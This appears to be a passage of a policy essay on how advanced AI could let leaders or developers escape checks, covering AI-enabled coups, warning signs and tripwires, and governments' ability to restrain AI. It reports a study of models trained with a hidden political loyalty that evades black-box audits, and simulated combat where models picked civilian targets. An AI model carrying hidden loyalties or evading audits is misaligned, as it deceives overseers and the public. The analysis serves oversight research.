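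Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the fullest account of this danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Like Anthropic's constitution for Claude, they start from the fact that even dictators need other people's cooperation. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt one, because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. AI that surpassed the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and could control robots, would weaken this protection in three ways.

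One sign is a leader replacing people with AI systems that obey only that leader. Forethought expects pressure for government AI to follow the law, so such loyalty would not arise by default. But a head of state is often also the formal head of the military, and has a respectable reason to demand that its systems obey. Designers would have to decide what a system should do when a president and a court disagree about what is legal. That question has no easy answer, and a government at war might deploy the systems before anyone had settled it.

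AI systems could also have secret loyalties, like human spies. The most likely culprit is the head of an AI company, who could tell the company's own AI to build the loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would then pass it on to the next, until an army bought one of the models. Ordinary testing might not reveal the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained fairly small models to favour one politician in certain conversations. Auditors who could only question the models found nothing unless they knew which politician to look for, and even then their standard techniques succeeded in at most 17% of attempts. Checking the training data worked better, so it matters a great deal how much access auditors have.

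The third danger is that a few people could keep the strongest AI capabilities to themselves. A president might demand sole access on national security grounds, then use it to plan a political campaign against the courts or hack the army's systems. This would worsen the other two dangers, because a leader with far better AI than the auditors could hide a secret loyalty from them.

A plotter could stage a coup without automating the whole army. In past coups, a few battalions have been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A leader could also avoid using force. Many governments lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, and cheap AI labour would let a leader investigate every political opponent while leaving allies alone.

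*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, by a group of legal scholars in Lawfare, reaches a similar conclusion. It adds that AI systems would not leak, whereas the public learned about the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up. It also argues that AI agents could finish an unlawful action before a judge had time to block it. Rozenshtein (2025) makes a historical version of this argument in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, saying that human limits restrained earlier expansions of presidential power and that AI removes those limits.

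There is also a reasonable case for more obedient government. Officials who can obstruct an unlawful order can also obstruct a lawful policy that people voted for, and the scholars writing in Lawfare accept that AI could make government more efficient and more responsive to elections. But a system built only for obedience removes resistance to unlawful orders along with resistance to lawful policies.

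### Counting the people who could refuse

The protection that people provide depends on how many of them an order needs. Suppose an unlawful order requires the help of *n* people, and each has an independent chance *r* of refusing or telling a journalist. The probability that at least one does so is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

If each person's chance of refusing or leaking, *r*, is 1%, an order that needs 300 people has a 95% chance of at least one refusal or leak. Automating half of those jobs lowers the chance to 78%. Automating nine-tenths of them, which leaves 30 people, lowers it to 26%. With ten people, it is about 10%.

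Real officials don't decide independently, because they watch what their colleagues do. A leader can also choose the most loyal ones for the worst jobs, so the chance that at least one of 300 people refuses may be well below 95%. Even then, one refusal may not stop the order. But the calculation still shows why the share of work done by AI is a poor measure of danger. A government that has automated 10% of its work could be more dangerous than one that has automated 50%, if the 10% includes approving wiretaps and the 50% leaves many people in positions where they can refuse.

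Overseers can turn the three dangers into things to observe:

| Danger | What to observe | Change for the worse |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal AI replaces people | How many people must still cooperate in each security and administrative function | The number nears zero for arrests, surveillance or the use of weapons |
| AI has an open or secret loyalty | Who writes the instructions of government AI, and who can inspect them and the training data | One office writes them and no outsider can check |
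| A few people have exclusive access | Whether courts and legislatures have comparable systems | The executive's lead over them grows |
| Any of the three | Whether agencies obey court orders about AI | An agency ignores an order, or claims that nobody is able to carry it out |

### Who still had to say yes in 2026

In the United States, the answer was still almost everyone. The Lawfare scholars wrote in mid-2026 that AI had not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch worked. Military spending suggests that this will change. *The Business of Military AI* (Ayoub, 2026) describes the Pentagon spending tens of billions of dollars to adopt new technology rapidly, and warns that military AI without oversight could endanger civil liberties and lives.

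In April 2026, the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that half of government sectors, services and operations would move within two years to AI agents capable of "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The government will judge ministers partly on how quickly they adopt the agents, which gives them little reason to object.

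Progress was still modest seven months later. ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reported in August that more than 100 officials had attended a workshop to launch the project's strategic track, where one official described the approach as "Human leads, AI enables". Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* reports that in late November the cabinet approved a strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, and the government named its first 17 AI partners. The strategy also calls for training 80,000 federal employees in AI, which would make little sense if the government planned to dismiss most of them soon.

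The target does not show how far officials in the UAE would lose the power to refuse abusive orders. Renewing driving licences automatically would take that power from almost nobody, but letting AI agents choose whom to investigate could take away a lot of it. The UAE is a monarchy with a mostly advisory legislature, so it already had few formal checks. The need for officials' cooperation is probably a more important check there than in a country with strong courts.

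### Who writes the instructions and who can check them

In the UAE, the executive both runs and oversees the government's AI agent project, as far as the public announcements show. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president who also chairs the Presidential Court, oversees the project, and the minister of cabinet affairs chairs its task force. The strategy calls for at least 90% of the AI agents to run inside secure government infrastructure. That would protect the country if a foreign supplier tried to cut it off, but would also make it harder for outsiders to see what the agents were doing. The announcements mention performance assessments but no independent auditor.

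In the United States, the Pentagon has pressed its suppliers to allow "all lawful uses". The protection this limit offers depends on who decides what is lawful. The executive's own lawyers decide first, and the Lawfare scholars list the politicisation of the military's legal corps among the trends that worry them. A court might eventually disagree, but only if somebody knew about the use and had the right to sue.

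Instructions to government AI can also strengthen checks on the government. In December 2026, Latchem reported in *Trump Judge Condemns ICE Over ‘Unimaginable’ Failures* that immigration officials had deported a man to Honduras although a judge had blocked his removal. The judge said that nobody seemed to have checked whether the man should be deported before putting him on the plane. Software that compared every planned removal with current court orders could have prevented the deportation. The Lawfare scholars ask whether government AI could comply with court orders automatically, or report abuses to Congress. If a government automates an agency and refuses to include such features even where they are cheap, overseers can treat the refusal as some evidence about its intentions.

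### What courts and legislatures have to work with

*As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that Senate offices can use chatbots such as ChatGPT but are not authorised to use the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate about AI safety. This seems easy to fix, since Congress controls its own budget and procedures. Until Congress fixes it, Senate staff have to judge claims about AI agents without using them in their work, while the officials and companies they question may use them every day.

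The courts are also moving slowly. In November 2026, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that the US judiciary's effort to write rules for AI had stalled and that officials were close to shelving it. Those involved could not agree on a definition of AI. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary has at least published a policy. Its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, updated in October, explains how judges use AI and what safeguards apply. Outsiders can compare the policy from year to year, though it doesn't show that judges' tools are as good as the government's.

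Courts' access to AI matters because they often defer to the executive on the grounds that it has more expertise, as the D.C. Circuit did in the Anthropic case. With systems comparable to the executive's, judges could test more of the government's technical claims themselves. Otherwise, their deference could grow as the executive's systems improve, even if the law stayed the same.

Forethought recommends sharing strong capabilities with the legislature, auditors and members of every major party. It makes an exception for military capabilities, which it says few people should have and several government bodies should oversee. For instance, sharing would let a committee use its own AI to look for loopholes in a surveillance programme instead of relying on the agency's description.

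### How much ordinary decline explains

Sceptics can point out that present AI could not replace most of the people who restrain a government. Forethought agreed in 2025 that all three dangers required AI far more capable than anything available at the time. AI has improved a great deal since, but in October 2026 OpenAI's agents still often failed at research tasks without human help. Soldiers and police also do physical work that robots cannot yet do as well.

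Military AI still depends on many people. Forethought notes that military AI systems only follow instructions, while human operators are responsible for keeping their use legal. People also maintain the equipment, move the fuel and repair the networks, and any of them can stop work. This dependence is probably the best reason to think an AI-enabled military coup was not close in 2026.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that military leaders will come to see AI as faster and possibly cheaper than human operators, and may consider it irresponsible not to switch. The paper suggests that countries might even insist that their adversaries keep humans in control of weapons, because a rival's soldiers can still disobey.

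An AI system can be obedient even when its military judgment is poor. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, cites a finding by the evaluator Vals that leading models chose civilians, ambulances and a real Iranian school as targets in simulated combat. A sensible general would not rely on such a system, but a leader who wanted an unlawful attack might find it more likely to comply than a trained officer.

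The most convincing objection is that checks on the US executive were weakening anyway. The Lawfare scholars list mass firings of inspectors general, less independence for the FBI and the Justice Department, and dubious prosecutions of political opponents, none of which requires AI. *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026) documents the kinds of conduct since January 2025 that have led judges to stop assuming that officials acted properly. In the Honduras case, a Trump-appointed judge wrote that violations of court orders in immigration cases had reached "a nearly unimaginable level".

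Another immigration case shows how weak a court's penalties can be. In January 2026, a judge in California ordered the government to speed up copying the personal phones of more than 800 immigration agents. In June, Homeland Security's lawyers admitted that the department had not provided the records, and said it was processing three government phones every two weeks. In August, the judge held the department in contempt and fined it $500 a day until it complied (Fry and Olmos, 2026, *California judge holds Homeland Security in contempt*). The fine comes to about $183,000 a year, and taxpayers pay it, so *s* in the deterrence condition is close to zero for the officials responsible.

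Few court orders about AI itself were available to compare with these, and no agency appears to have openly defied one. When the Pentagon lost one of its two cases against Anthropic, it relied on a designation under a different law, which is hard bargaining rather than defiance. So ordinary causes explain most of the signs visible in the United States by late 2026. These causes may also make a later loss of oversight to AI more likely, because an executive that has already removed its inspectors will meet less resistance when it automates.

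### Evidence that would point to AI

Timing and comparisons between agencies would help separate the effect of AI from that of general political pressure. Suppose internal complaints and refusals fall by 60% in agencies that have given most of their work to AI, and by 45% in agencies that people still run. Political pressure probably explains most of the decline, and AI at most about 15 percentage points. Even that could be too high, since a leader may automate the most troublesome agencies first.

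Overseers should also look at who or what replaced an official who refused to comply. A president who fires an inspector and appoints a friend is using an old technique, and the friend may still refuse to do something worse. If software takes over the job and no person has to approve its decisions, AI has removed a check. Overseers should then ask whether a new government could restore that check. It can appoint a new inspector general within months, but rebuilding a department whose caseworkers left long ago could take years.

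Another sign is that an agency finishes thousands of actions before a court can hear the first complaint, when its human staff could not have worked that fast. AI has then made the court's order less useful, even if the agency obeys it perfectly. AI also makes an agency's excuses for delay easier to judge. An agency without AI might lack the staff to copy more than three phones in two weeks. If an agency had AI agents that planned raids overnight and still took two weeks to copy three phones, a judge could fairly conclude that it did not want to comply.

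### Applying the five tests to a government

Governments usually have to announce, fund and buy AI systems before they can depend on them, which can give overseers a year or more of warning. The UAE, for example, published its target two years ahead. But once the systems are in place, a leader could change every copy's instructions overnight, whereas replacing thousands of officials takes years. Overseers therefore need to measure their warning time to deployment, not to the first unlawful order.

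Overseers can follow civilian projects fairly easily through budgets and contracts. Military and intelligence systems are much harder to follow because the technology is secret as well as difficult to understand. Legislators with security clearance could ask how many people must approve each type of action, which wouldn't require them to learn how any weapon works.

If a government let armed or surveillance systems act without approval from anyone outside the leader's office, that would be strong evidence of a decisive gap, even if the government had not yet misused them. Defying court orders and dismissing inspectors are also serious, but they are far more common and occur in many countries where AI plays no part, so they are weak evidence of AI's role.

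A government can inflate the number of people able to refuse by keeping people in the process who do not really decide anything. An official who approves 960 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 30 seconds for each. Auditors could add plainly unlawful recommendations to the queue and count how many the official rejects. If nearly all get through, the auditors should not count that official as able to refuse.

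The Senate lacks advanced tools, apparently for want of will, since senators could presumably authorise and pay for them. It is harder to know whether a court could still stop a government's AI, but a judge could test this in an ordinary case by ordering an agency to suspend one automated function for a day and having an independent expert confirm that it had stopped. If the agency's technicians obeyed despite their political superiors' objections, the court would still have some power over the system. If the technicians could not stop the function, or no longer worked there, Congress would have good reason to halt further automation until someone outside the leader's office could switch the system off.

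## Combining the signs into a warning system

No single sign described so far can establish that a gap has become decisive. Overseers can learn more from several signs together if someone has decided beforehand how to combine them and what to do about the result.

Finance and military intelligence have run warning systems for decades, with modest success. The best single sign of a currency crisis raised the estimated chance of one from about 27% to 62%, but it gave no signal before four crises in ten. In November 1950, American intelligence analysts warned of a major Chinese attack in Korea about ten days before it came, and commanders did not act on the warning. No government appears to have built such a system for AI-empowered actors. One could do so in six steps:

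1. Choose one actor and the overseers responsible for checking it.
2. Choose a few measures of what those overseers can still make the actor do.
3. Record a baseline for each measure.
4. Set tripwires, which are thresholds fixed in advance that trigger actions agreed in advance.
5. Name the people who must watch the measures and the people who must respond.
6. Review misses and false alarms on a fixed date.

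### Start with one actor and its overseers

Since power is a relation between two parties, a warning system has to track one pair at a time. The academics who proposed an AI Power Disparity Index in September 2025 start from the same idea, and they think a single score for a company's total power would be futile. For each pair of actors, the index would describe one actor's power over the other along six dimensions, which come largely from the political scientist Robert Dahl. The right-hand column below applies them to the European Commission's power over OpenAI:

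| Dimension | Meaning | The Commission's power over OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Resources the actor can draw on | The AI Act and control of access to the EU market |
| Means | Ways of using those resources | Requests for information, inspections, fines, recalls |
| Scope | Choices of the other actor that it can affect | Mainly what OpenAI offers in Europe |
| Degree | How much it changes the probability of each choice | Unknown until it gives an order that OpenAI dislikes |
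| Cost to the first actor | What using the power costs | Disruption for European customers |
| Cost to the second actor | What complying or refusing costs | Changes to its products, or fines and lost sales |

Most published statistics about AI power, such as revenue and chip counts, describe bases. Bases have no effect until an actor uses them, and whether the gap is decisive depends more on degree and the two costs than on bases. OpenAI also has some power over the Commission, so an analyst should fill in the table in that direction too.

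The index is still a design, with no measurements. Its designers want to settle the details with the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read a summary of the answers and revise their own. The experts would come from companies, governments, universities and civil society. They would start with an open discussion of whether the index is feasible, then repeat the rounds until their answers stopped changing. Anonymity is useful because a campaigner might hesitate to contradict a famous AI researcher in person.

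Cynthia Grabo, a US intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980, agrees in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) that anonymity helps people who fear their superiors. But she warns that Delphi gives votes to people who have not studied the evidence and pulls opinions towards the middle. In her experience, a minority often made the most accurate warning judgments. A panel on AI could reduce this problem by reporting the full range of its answers and the reasons behind the most extreme ones.

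To work as a warning system, the index would also need more detail. It starts with four groups (academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments), and an average for the whole sector would not show that a regulator is losing control of one developer. The designers accept that they may have to split the groups.

### What finance learned about choosing signs

Economists have tested warning signs far more thoroughly than anyone in AI governance has. In the 1990s, Graciela Kaminsky, Saul Lizondo and Carmen Reinhart developed the signals method, which follows one statistic at a time and records a signal whenever it passes a threshold. Every month then belongs in one of four boxes:

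| | A crisis follows within the window | No crisis follows |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | *A* (good signal) | *B* (false alarm) |
| No signal | *C* (miss) | *D* (correct silence) |

For currency crises the window is 24 months. The noise-to-signal ratio divides the rate of false alarms by the rate of good signals:

noise-to-signal ratio = [*B* ÷ (*B* + *D*)] ÷ [*A* ÷ (*A* + *C*)].

At a ratio of 1, the statistic passes its threshold just as often when no crisis is coming, so a signal is worthless. Lower ratios are better. Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000), in *Early Warning System*, applied the method to 87 currency crises and 29 banking crises in 25 countries. Some of their results were:

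| Sign | Type of crisis | Noise-to-signal ratio | Crises with at least one signal | Chance of a crisis: overall → after a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate | Currency | 0.22 | 58% | 27% → 62% |
| Stock prices | Currency | 0.46 | 66% | 29% → 48% |
| Real exchange rate | Banking | 0.35 | 52% | 10% → 24% |
| Real interest rate gap with other countries | Banking | 0.73 | 100% | 12% → 16% |
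| Imports | Banking | 1.75 | 64% | 10% → 6% |

The interest rate gap gave a signal before every banking crisis, but it gave so many at other times that a signal raised the chance of a crisis by only about four percentage points. Anyone who promotes a warning sign for AI by listing the disasters it would have caught should also have to say how often it would have given a false alarm.

Later tests were less favorable to the method. Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, tried it at the US Federal Reserve. Her version showed that several Asian economies were vulnerable months before the crisis of July 1997, but it often missed crises or predicted ones that never came. She recommends using it as a diagnostic tool alongside ordinary study of each country. According to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*, later research similarly found that the method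 beats random guessing but raises many false alarms and cannot predict exactly when a crisis will come.

AI overseers are in a much worse position because they have no confirmed case of a decisive gap with a frontier developer to learn from. Without one, nobody can calculate a noise-to-signal ratio for signs such as government dependence or defied orders. Overseers could still estimate the false-alarm rate by checking how often each sign appears in industries where regulators remain in control, such as banking or aviation. The other part of the ratio, how often each sign appears when the gap is decisive, has to come from expert judgment, and a warning system should label it as such.

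Intelligence agencies faced a similar shortage of cases. From about 1948 they wrote lists of steps that an enemy might take before attacking. They based these lists on logic, history, the enemy's military doctrine and its behaviour in recent crises. Grabo points out that even a major crisis involves only a small fraction of the steps on such a list, and that intelligence collectors see only some of those. The absence of observations for most signs on an AI watch list is therefore only limited reassurance.

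One of Grabo's main lessons does not apply well to AI developers. She thinks an extraordinary military buildup is often the single most valuable sign that a state intends to attack, because states rarely pay for one without expecting to use it. AI developers, however, have an ordinary commercial reason to build enormous data centres.

### Baselines for each relationship

The signals method flags the same extreme share of each country's own history, such as the worst tenth of months, so the threshold differs by country. By Edison's figures, a 25% loss of foreign reserves would count as a warning in Korea or Thailand but not in Mexico, where the threshold was almost 50%.

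AI overseers need the same flexibility. A defence department may tolerate a seven-month switch between suppliers if it keeps the old model running, but the same delay could be ruinous for a benefits agency whose foreign supplier can cut it off overnight.

Most AI statistics are too recent to show a long-term trend, but an overseer can compare AI with other industries over the same period. If a regulator obtains documents from airlines and banks in three weeks but from frontier developers in three months, that difference is a usable baseline. The overseer should record its date, source and method immediately, because anyone who later dislikes the result will have an incentive to describe them differently.

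### Averages hide a broken link

Once overseers have several measures, they may want to average them into one score. This can hide the failure they most need to see.

Suppose a panel estimates four probabilities for a developer that breaks a serious rule. Evaluators have a 0.9 chance of getting access to the model, a 0.9 chance of recognising the violation once they have access, and the regulator then has a 0.9 chance of winning its case. But the chance that the developer obeys the resulting order is only 0.05. The average is

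(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.05) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.69,

which looks respectable. But overseers need all four steps to succeed, and the chance of that is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04.

Making the first three steps perfect would raise the average to 0.76 but the chance of success only to 0.05. Raising the chance of obedience alone to 0.5 would raise the chance of success to 0.36. A government that used the average might spend money on better evaluators when its real problem was that it could not enforce orders.

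Multiplying is just as misleading when any one of several overseers would be enough. If a regulator, a court and a legislature each had an independent 0.3 chance of compelling the developer, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, so the average of 0.3 would make the situation look worse than it is. However, if all three relied on the same small team of evaluators, they would tend to fail together and 0.66 would be too high. Analysts therefore need to work out which parts of oversight depend on one another before they combine the probabilities.

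### Two signs may be one piece of evidence

Analysts can use Bayes' theorem to update the probability that the gap is becoming decisive when a sign appears. They convert the starting probability into odds, then multiply the odds by how many times more likely the sign is if the gap is becoming decisive than if it is not.

Suppose the analyst starts with a 10% probability that the gap is decisive, or odds of 1 to 9, and then sees a sign that is four times as likely to appear if the gap is decisive as if it is not. The odds become 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%. This sign would be nearly as informative as the real exchange rate was for currency crises. The exchange rate had a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.22, so its signal was about 4.5 times as likely before a crisis as at other times.

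Suppose a second sign appears that is also four times as likely when the gap is becoming decisive as when it is not. If the two signs are independent, the odds become 16 to 9, or a probability of 64%. But the signs may have the same cause. For example, a government that wants tighter control of AI testing might both silence its evaluator and withhold its testing framework. If the second sign follows the first in 90% of cases where the gap is becoming decisive and in 60% of cases where it is not, then it is only 1.5 times as likely in the decisive cases. The odds become 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%.

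On Grabo's scale for intelligence estimates, "probable" means 60–90% and "improbable" means 10–40%. An analyst who treated the two signs as independent would tell a minister that a decisive gap was probable, when the evidence put it only just above the improbable range. Reports should therefore give the probability as a number as well as a word.

Officials can also make the opposite mistake, which Grabo describes, of dismissing a warning by finding a harmless explanation for each sign in turn. Four independent signs, each only twice as likely if the gap is decisive as if it isn't, would together raise the probability of a decisive gap from 10% to 64%, although none of them would be alarming by itself.

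The absence of a sign is also evidence, provided the watchers would have seen the sign had it been there. If the analyst at 31% had been watching for an independent sign that appears in 80% of bad cases and 20% of sound ones, its absence would bring the probability back down to 10%. Grabo warns that statistical techniques may neglect this sort of evidence.

Analysts have applied Bayes' theorem to old intelligence files. Grabo reports one study that used the evidence from before the Cuban missile crisis. In mid-September 1962, the odds were more than 3 to 1 against Soviet strategic missiles being in Cuba. By the end of the first week of October, about a week before the Americans found the missiles, the odds were even. Grabo is rightly cautious about such results, because studies done afterwards tend to leave out the irrelevant reports and time pressure that analysts faced. She thinks the method's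 main benefit is that it makes people examine the evidence more carefully, whatever number they reach.

### Tripwires that leave time to act

A tripwire should not depend on "clear evidence" that a developer is beyond control. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, published by the US Army War College, describes a planning session where officers tried to define an unambiguous warning of war and were still arguing after more than 90 minutes. The article uses the attack on Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to show that waiting for certainty can be disastrous.

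A good tripwire specifies a number or event that two people who disagree about AI would both recognise, along with an action and a deadline. For the US government and a frontier developer, a set might look like this:

| Sign | Tripwire | Action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Replacing a supplier would take longer than a critical function could cope without it | Approve a second supplier and rehearse the switch | 6 months |
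| Evaluation | Evaluators saw fewer than 80% of new frontier models at least 30 days before release | A committee questions the developers and the agency under oath | 60 days |
| Unreleased systems | The hidden lead exceeds six months of progress at the old rate | Place an inspector inside the company with access to internal logs | 30 days |
| Enforcement | A developer misses a deadline for handing over incident logs | Ask a court to order it to comply | 14 days |
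| Computing power | One developer's share of frontier compute rises by 10 percentage points in a year | Inspect its largest sites and time a trial pause | 90 days |
| Checks inside government | Software begins to approve arrests or strikes that a person used to approve | Stop funding further automation of that function | 30 days |

The thresholds are illustrative, since nobody has the data to calibrate them, and several of the actions would need new laws. But most of the actions would cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, so a false alarm is tolerable. A more disruptive action, such as suspending a model that hospitals use, should require more than one tripwire to be triggered.

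Requiring two tripwires to go off before raising an alarm can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose each of the six tripwires has a 5% chance of going off in a year when oversight is sound. If they are independent, the chance that at least one goes off is 26%, but the chance that two or more do is only 3%. If each has a 60% chance of going off when the gap is becoming decisive, the two-tripwire rule still catches 96% of such cases. Real signs are not fully independent, so the benefit would be smaller.

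The action also has to take effect before the point of no return. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could first enforce its rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, about 63 months later, although negotiators added those particular rules along the way. California was much quicker with SB 53, which a state senator introduced in January 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. (The legislature had already spent much of 2024 on a similar bill, which the governor vetoed.)

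Suppose a sign gives 24 months of lead time at the old pace of AI progress. If progress doubles in speed, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic, and the danger comes from what the AI can do, the same sign gives only 12:

| Response | Reaction time | Time to spare with 24 months' lead | Time to spare with 12 months' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law at the speed of the EU AI Act | 63 months | 39 months too late | 51 months too late |
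| A law at the speed of SB 53 | 12 months | 12 months | None |
| An order under a power that already exists | 1 month (assumed) | 23 months | 11 months |

Even the zero in the middle row is optimistic, because both laws' reaction times start when someone proposed a bill, and overseers must first notice the sign and decide to act. If that took three months, a law as fast as California's would arrive three months late. Epoch AI's estimates of developers' computing power came out nine months after the event, and a statistic with that delay would use up most of the 12 months before anyone had read it.

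Faster AI progress shortens only some lead times, because builders still need years to finish a large campus and contracts still expire on the same date. Where lead times do shrink, passing new legislation after a tripwire is crossed becomes too slow a response. Legislatures would have to grant the powers beforehand and allow officials to use them once the tripwire is crossed.

### Somebody has to answer the alarm

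Grabo's account of Korea shows how a warning can fail even after analysts have done their job. American forces first detected Chinese troops in Korea on about 26 October 1950. On 15 November, an interagency intelligence committee gave what Grabo calls a substantial warning of major intervention. But nobody ordered American and allied forces to stop advancing or prepare their defences, and the Chinese launched a massive offensive on 26 November. Grabo argues that one staff officer who convinced General Douglas MacArthur in time could have achieved more than any number of judgments made in Washington.

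She concludes that a warning does not exist until it reaches a policymaker who knows that he has been warned. An AI warning system could enforce this by naming one official for each tripwire. That official would sign for the warning, then either take the agreed action by the deadline or give the legislature written reasons for refusing. If the official did neither, the action would begin automatically. Only reversible actions should start this way, since a faulty measurement could otherwise shut down something people need.

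When the actor is the government, the official cannot work for the person the warning is about. A warning that a president has removed human approval from surveillance should go to legislators from more than one party, and perhaps to a court, at the same time as to the White House.

The people watching for the signs need protection as well. After the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, Grabo asked a senior intelligence officer why the agencies had not called an invasion probable despite all the evidence. He said they had been afraid of being wrong. She observes that a false alarm usually does an analyst more harm than a missed attack, because the analyst can always blame a miss on insufficient evidence. She also thinks agencies gave only restrained warnings of North Korea's attack in June 1950 partly because they expected Washington to do nothing about an attack. If nobody has to respond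 to warnings about AI, the watchers may eventually stop sending them.

Grabo also wants warning specialists to be separate from the analysts who write daily reports, because those analysts are too busy during a crisis to look back at evidence from months earlier. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August had moved to the border in early May. The last days before an attack can be quieter than the preceding weeks, so someone who reads only the latest news may conclude that the danger has passed. People monitoring AI could make the same mistake if a developer's disputes with regulators died down because the regulators had given up.

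### When the watched party supplies the numbers

Before the Asian crisis, official figures made some countries look safer than they were. According to Goldstein, Kaminsky and Reinhart's *Assessing Financial Vulnerability* (2000), Thailand and South Korea each had less usable foreign currency than the published totals suggested, because Thailand had made commitments in the currency markets and South Korea had lent reserves to commercial banks. Credit ratings hardly changed before the crisis. For example, the rating agency Moody's gave South Korea the same rating in late June 1997 as in January 1996, and cut it only after the crisis had begun.

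At least one measure that bank regulators rely on has also given poor warning of crises. Reinhart and colleagues cite research on Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela in which the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, a standard measure of a bank's safety, gave a signal before only 7% of crises and had a noise-to-signal ratio of 2.86. The gap between banks' lending and deposit rates gave a signal before 73% and had a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.28. Three countries are a small sample, but the result suggests that the interest rates banks charged and paid were a better warning sign than the capital ratio they had to report.

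Contracts, electricity use and the results of unannounced drills are better evidence for an AI warning system than developers' own summaries. Where only the developer has the data, overseers can collect two measures that would be hard to falsify together, such as a staff survey on AI use and the computing logs for the same month. They also need a rule for missing data. If a developer redacts a figure or sends it more than 30 days late, the system could treat the warning threshold for that figure as crossed until an inspector with the right clearance has seen it. Some innocent delays would cause alarms, but without such a rule a developer could avoid an alarm by withholding the figure.

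Overseers may also be tempted to move a threshold once someone has crossed it. Revisions are sometimes justified, since improving algorithms make any fixed limit on training compute out of date within a year or two, but they can also erase a warning. A simple protection, for baselines as well as thresholds, is to apply changes only to future readings and to publish results under the old and new versions side by side for a year.

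Publishing a warning can do harm. *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data* notes that investors may turn a predicted currency crisis into a real one. Goldstein and colleagues mention a related worry that rating agencies and bodies such as the International Monetary Fund stay quiet for fear of being blamed for the crisis. If an AI watcher announced that a ministry could survive only two months without its supplier, the supplier would learn how hard it could bargain. The watcher could send such details to legislators privately and publish only that the ministry had crossed a tripwire and when it must respond, so that the public could still see whether anyone had responded.

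### Reviewing misses and false alarms

A review of warnings needs more than two grades. Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warning outcomes range from full success to complete failure. Korea in November 1950 would fall somewhere in the middle, because the analysts gave a warning and the commanders did not use it. If reviewers had recorded it simply as an intelligence failure, they might have hired more analysts without addressing why the commanders did not use the warning.

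False alarms are harder to judge. If a government is warned that it depends too heavily on one developer, approves a second supplier and then has no trouble, the warning may have been wrong, or the government's response may have prevented the trouble. Reviewers can tell the difference only if the system recorded what overseers did after each warning and what they expected to happen if they did nothing.

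The choice of score also affects which signs a reviewer keeps. In Edison's enlarged sample, the real exchange rate ranked first on the noise-to-signal ratio but only fifteenth on the share of crises it caught, because it gave many good signals before some crises and none before many others. A reviewer who used only the share of crises caught would drop the sign that ranked best on the other score. Edison also had trouble reproducing the original results. She identified 70 crises where the earlier researchers had found 72, and the dates differed for some countries. AI watchers should therefore keep their raw data and calculations so that others can repeat the work.

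Overseers should fix the date of the review beforehand, because people overreact after a failure. Grabo recalls that the officials who had least expected the invasion of Czechoslovakia suddenly became the most worried that the Soviet Union would invade Romania too, although there was almost no sign of troops massing on the Romanian border. After an AI disaster, a similar panic could lead overseers to lower every threshold at once, and officials would learn to ignore the system because of the resulting false alarms.

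Nobody has yet confirmed a decisive gap, so the first reviews would have to rely on smaller events. Australia's Medicare breach is a good candidate because the released emails show where the 92 days of delay occurred. A reviewer could ask which tripwire would have gone off, on what day, and who would have received the alert. The following year, the reviewer could repeat the exercise with a planted incident to see whether the delay had shrunk.

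## Deciding when to act if the point of no return cannot be seen

Overseers can set a tripwire well ahead of a danger only if they know roughly where the danger begins. With AI, nobody knows how many more months of progress, or how many more chips in how many more countries, would leave governments unable to regain control. Overseers therefore have to either act on early evidence that may turn out to mean nothing, or wait for clearer evidence and risk acting too late.

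The right choice depends heavily on how burdensome the action is. Hard limits on AI development are worth imposing under some reasonable guesses about the risk but not others. Reporting requirements for models, incidents and chips are much less burdensome, so they make sense under many more of those guesses.

### What governments could lose

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes how governments could unknowingly lose the option to restrain AI. Governments have this option if they could still impose sufficient restrictions after coming to believe that further frontier development posed unacceptable risks, even if they don't want any restrictions today.

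The option to stop AI development is harder to keep than the power to compel one developer. A government might control every AI company in its country and still lose the option because a rival country kept training stronger models. Conversely, a small country's regulator may be unable to compel an American developer even while the US and China together could still stop development.

Barnett works out what could destroy the option by starting from a specific plan, based on a treaty proposal he helped write. Governments would ban training runs above a fixed amount of compute, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would undermine the ban. Each country would let others verify that it was complying. People could keep using existing models.

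The plan focuses on training because a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch small clusters as well as large ones. Its developer could not prove to a rival country that it had deleted every copy, even if it had.

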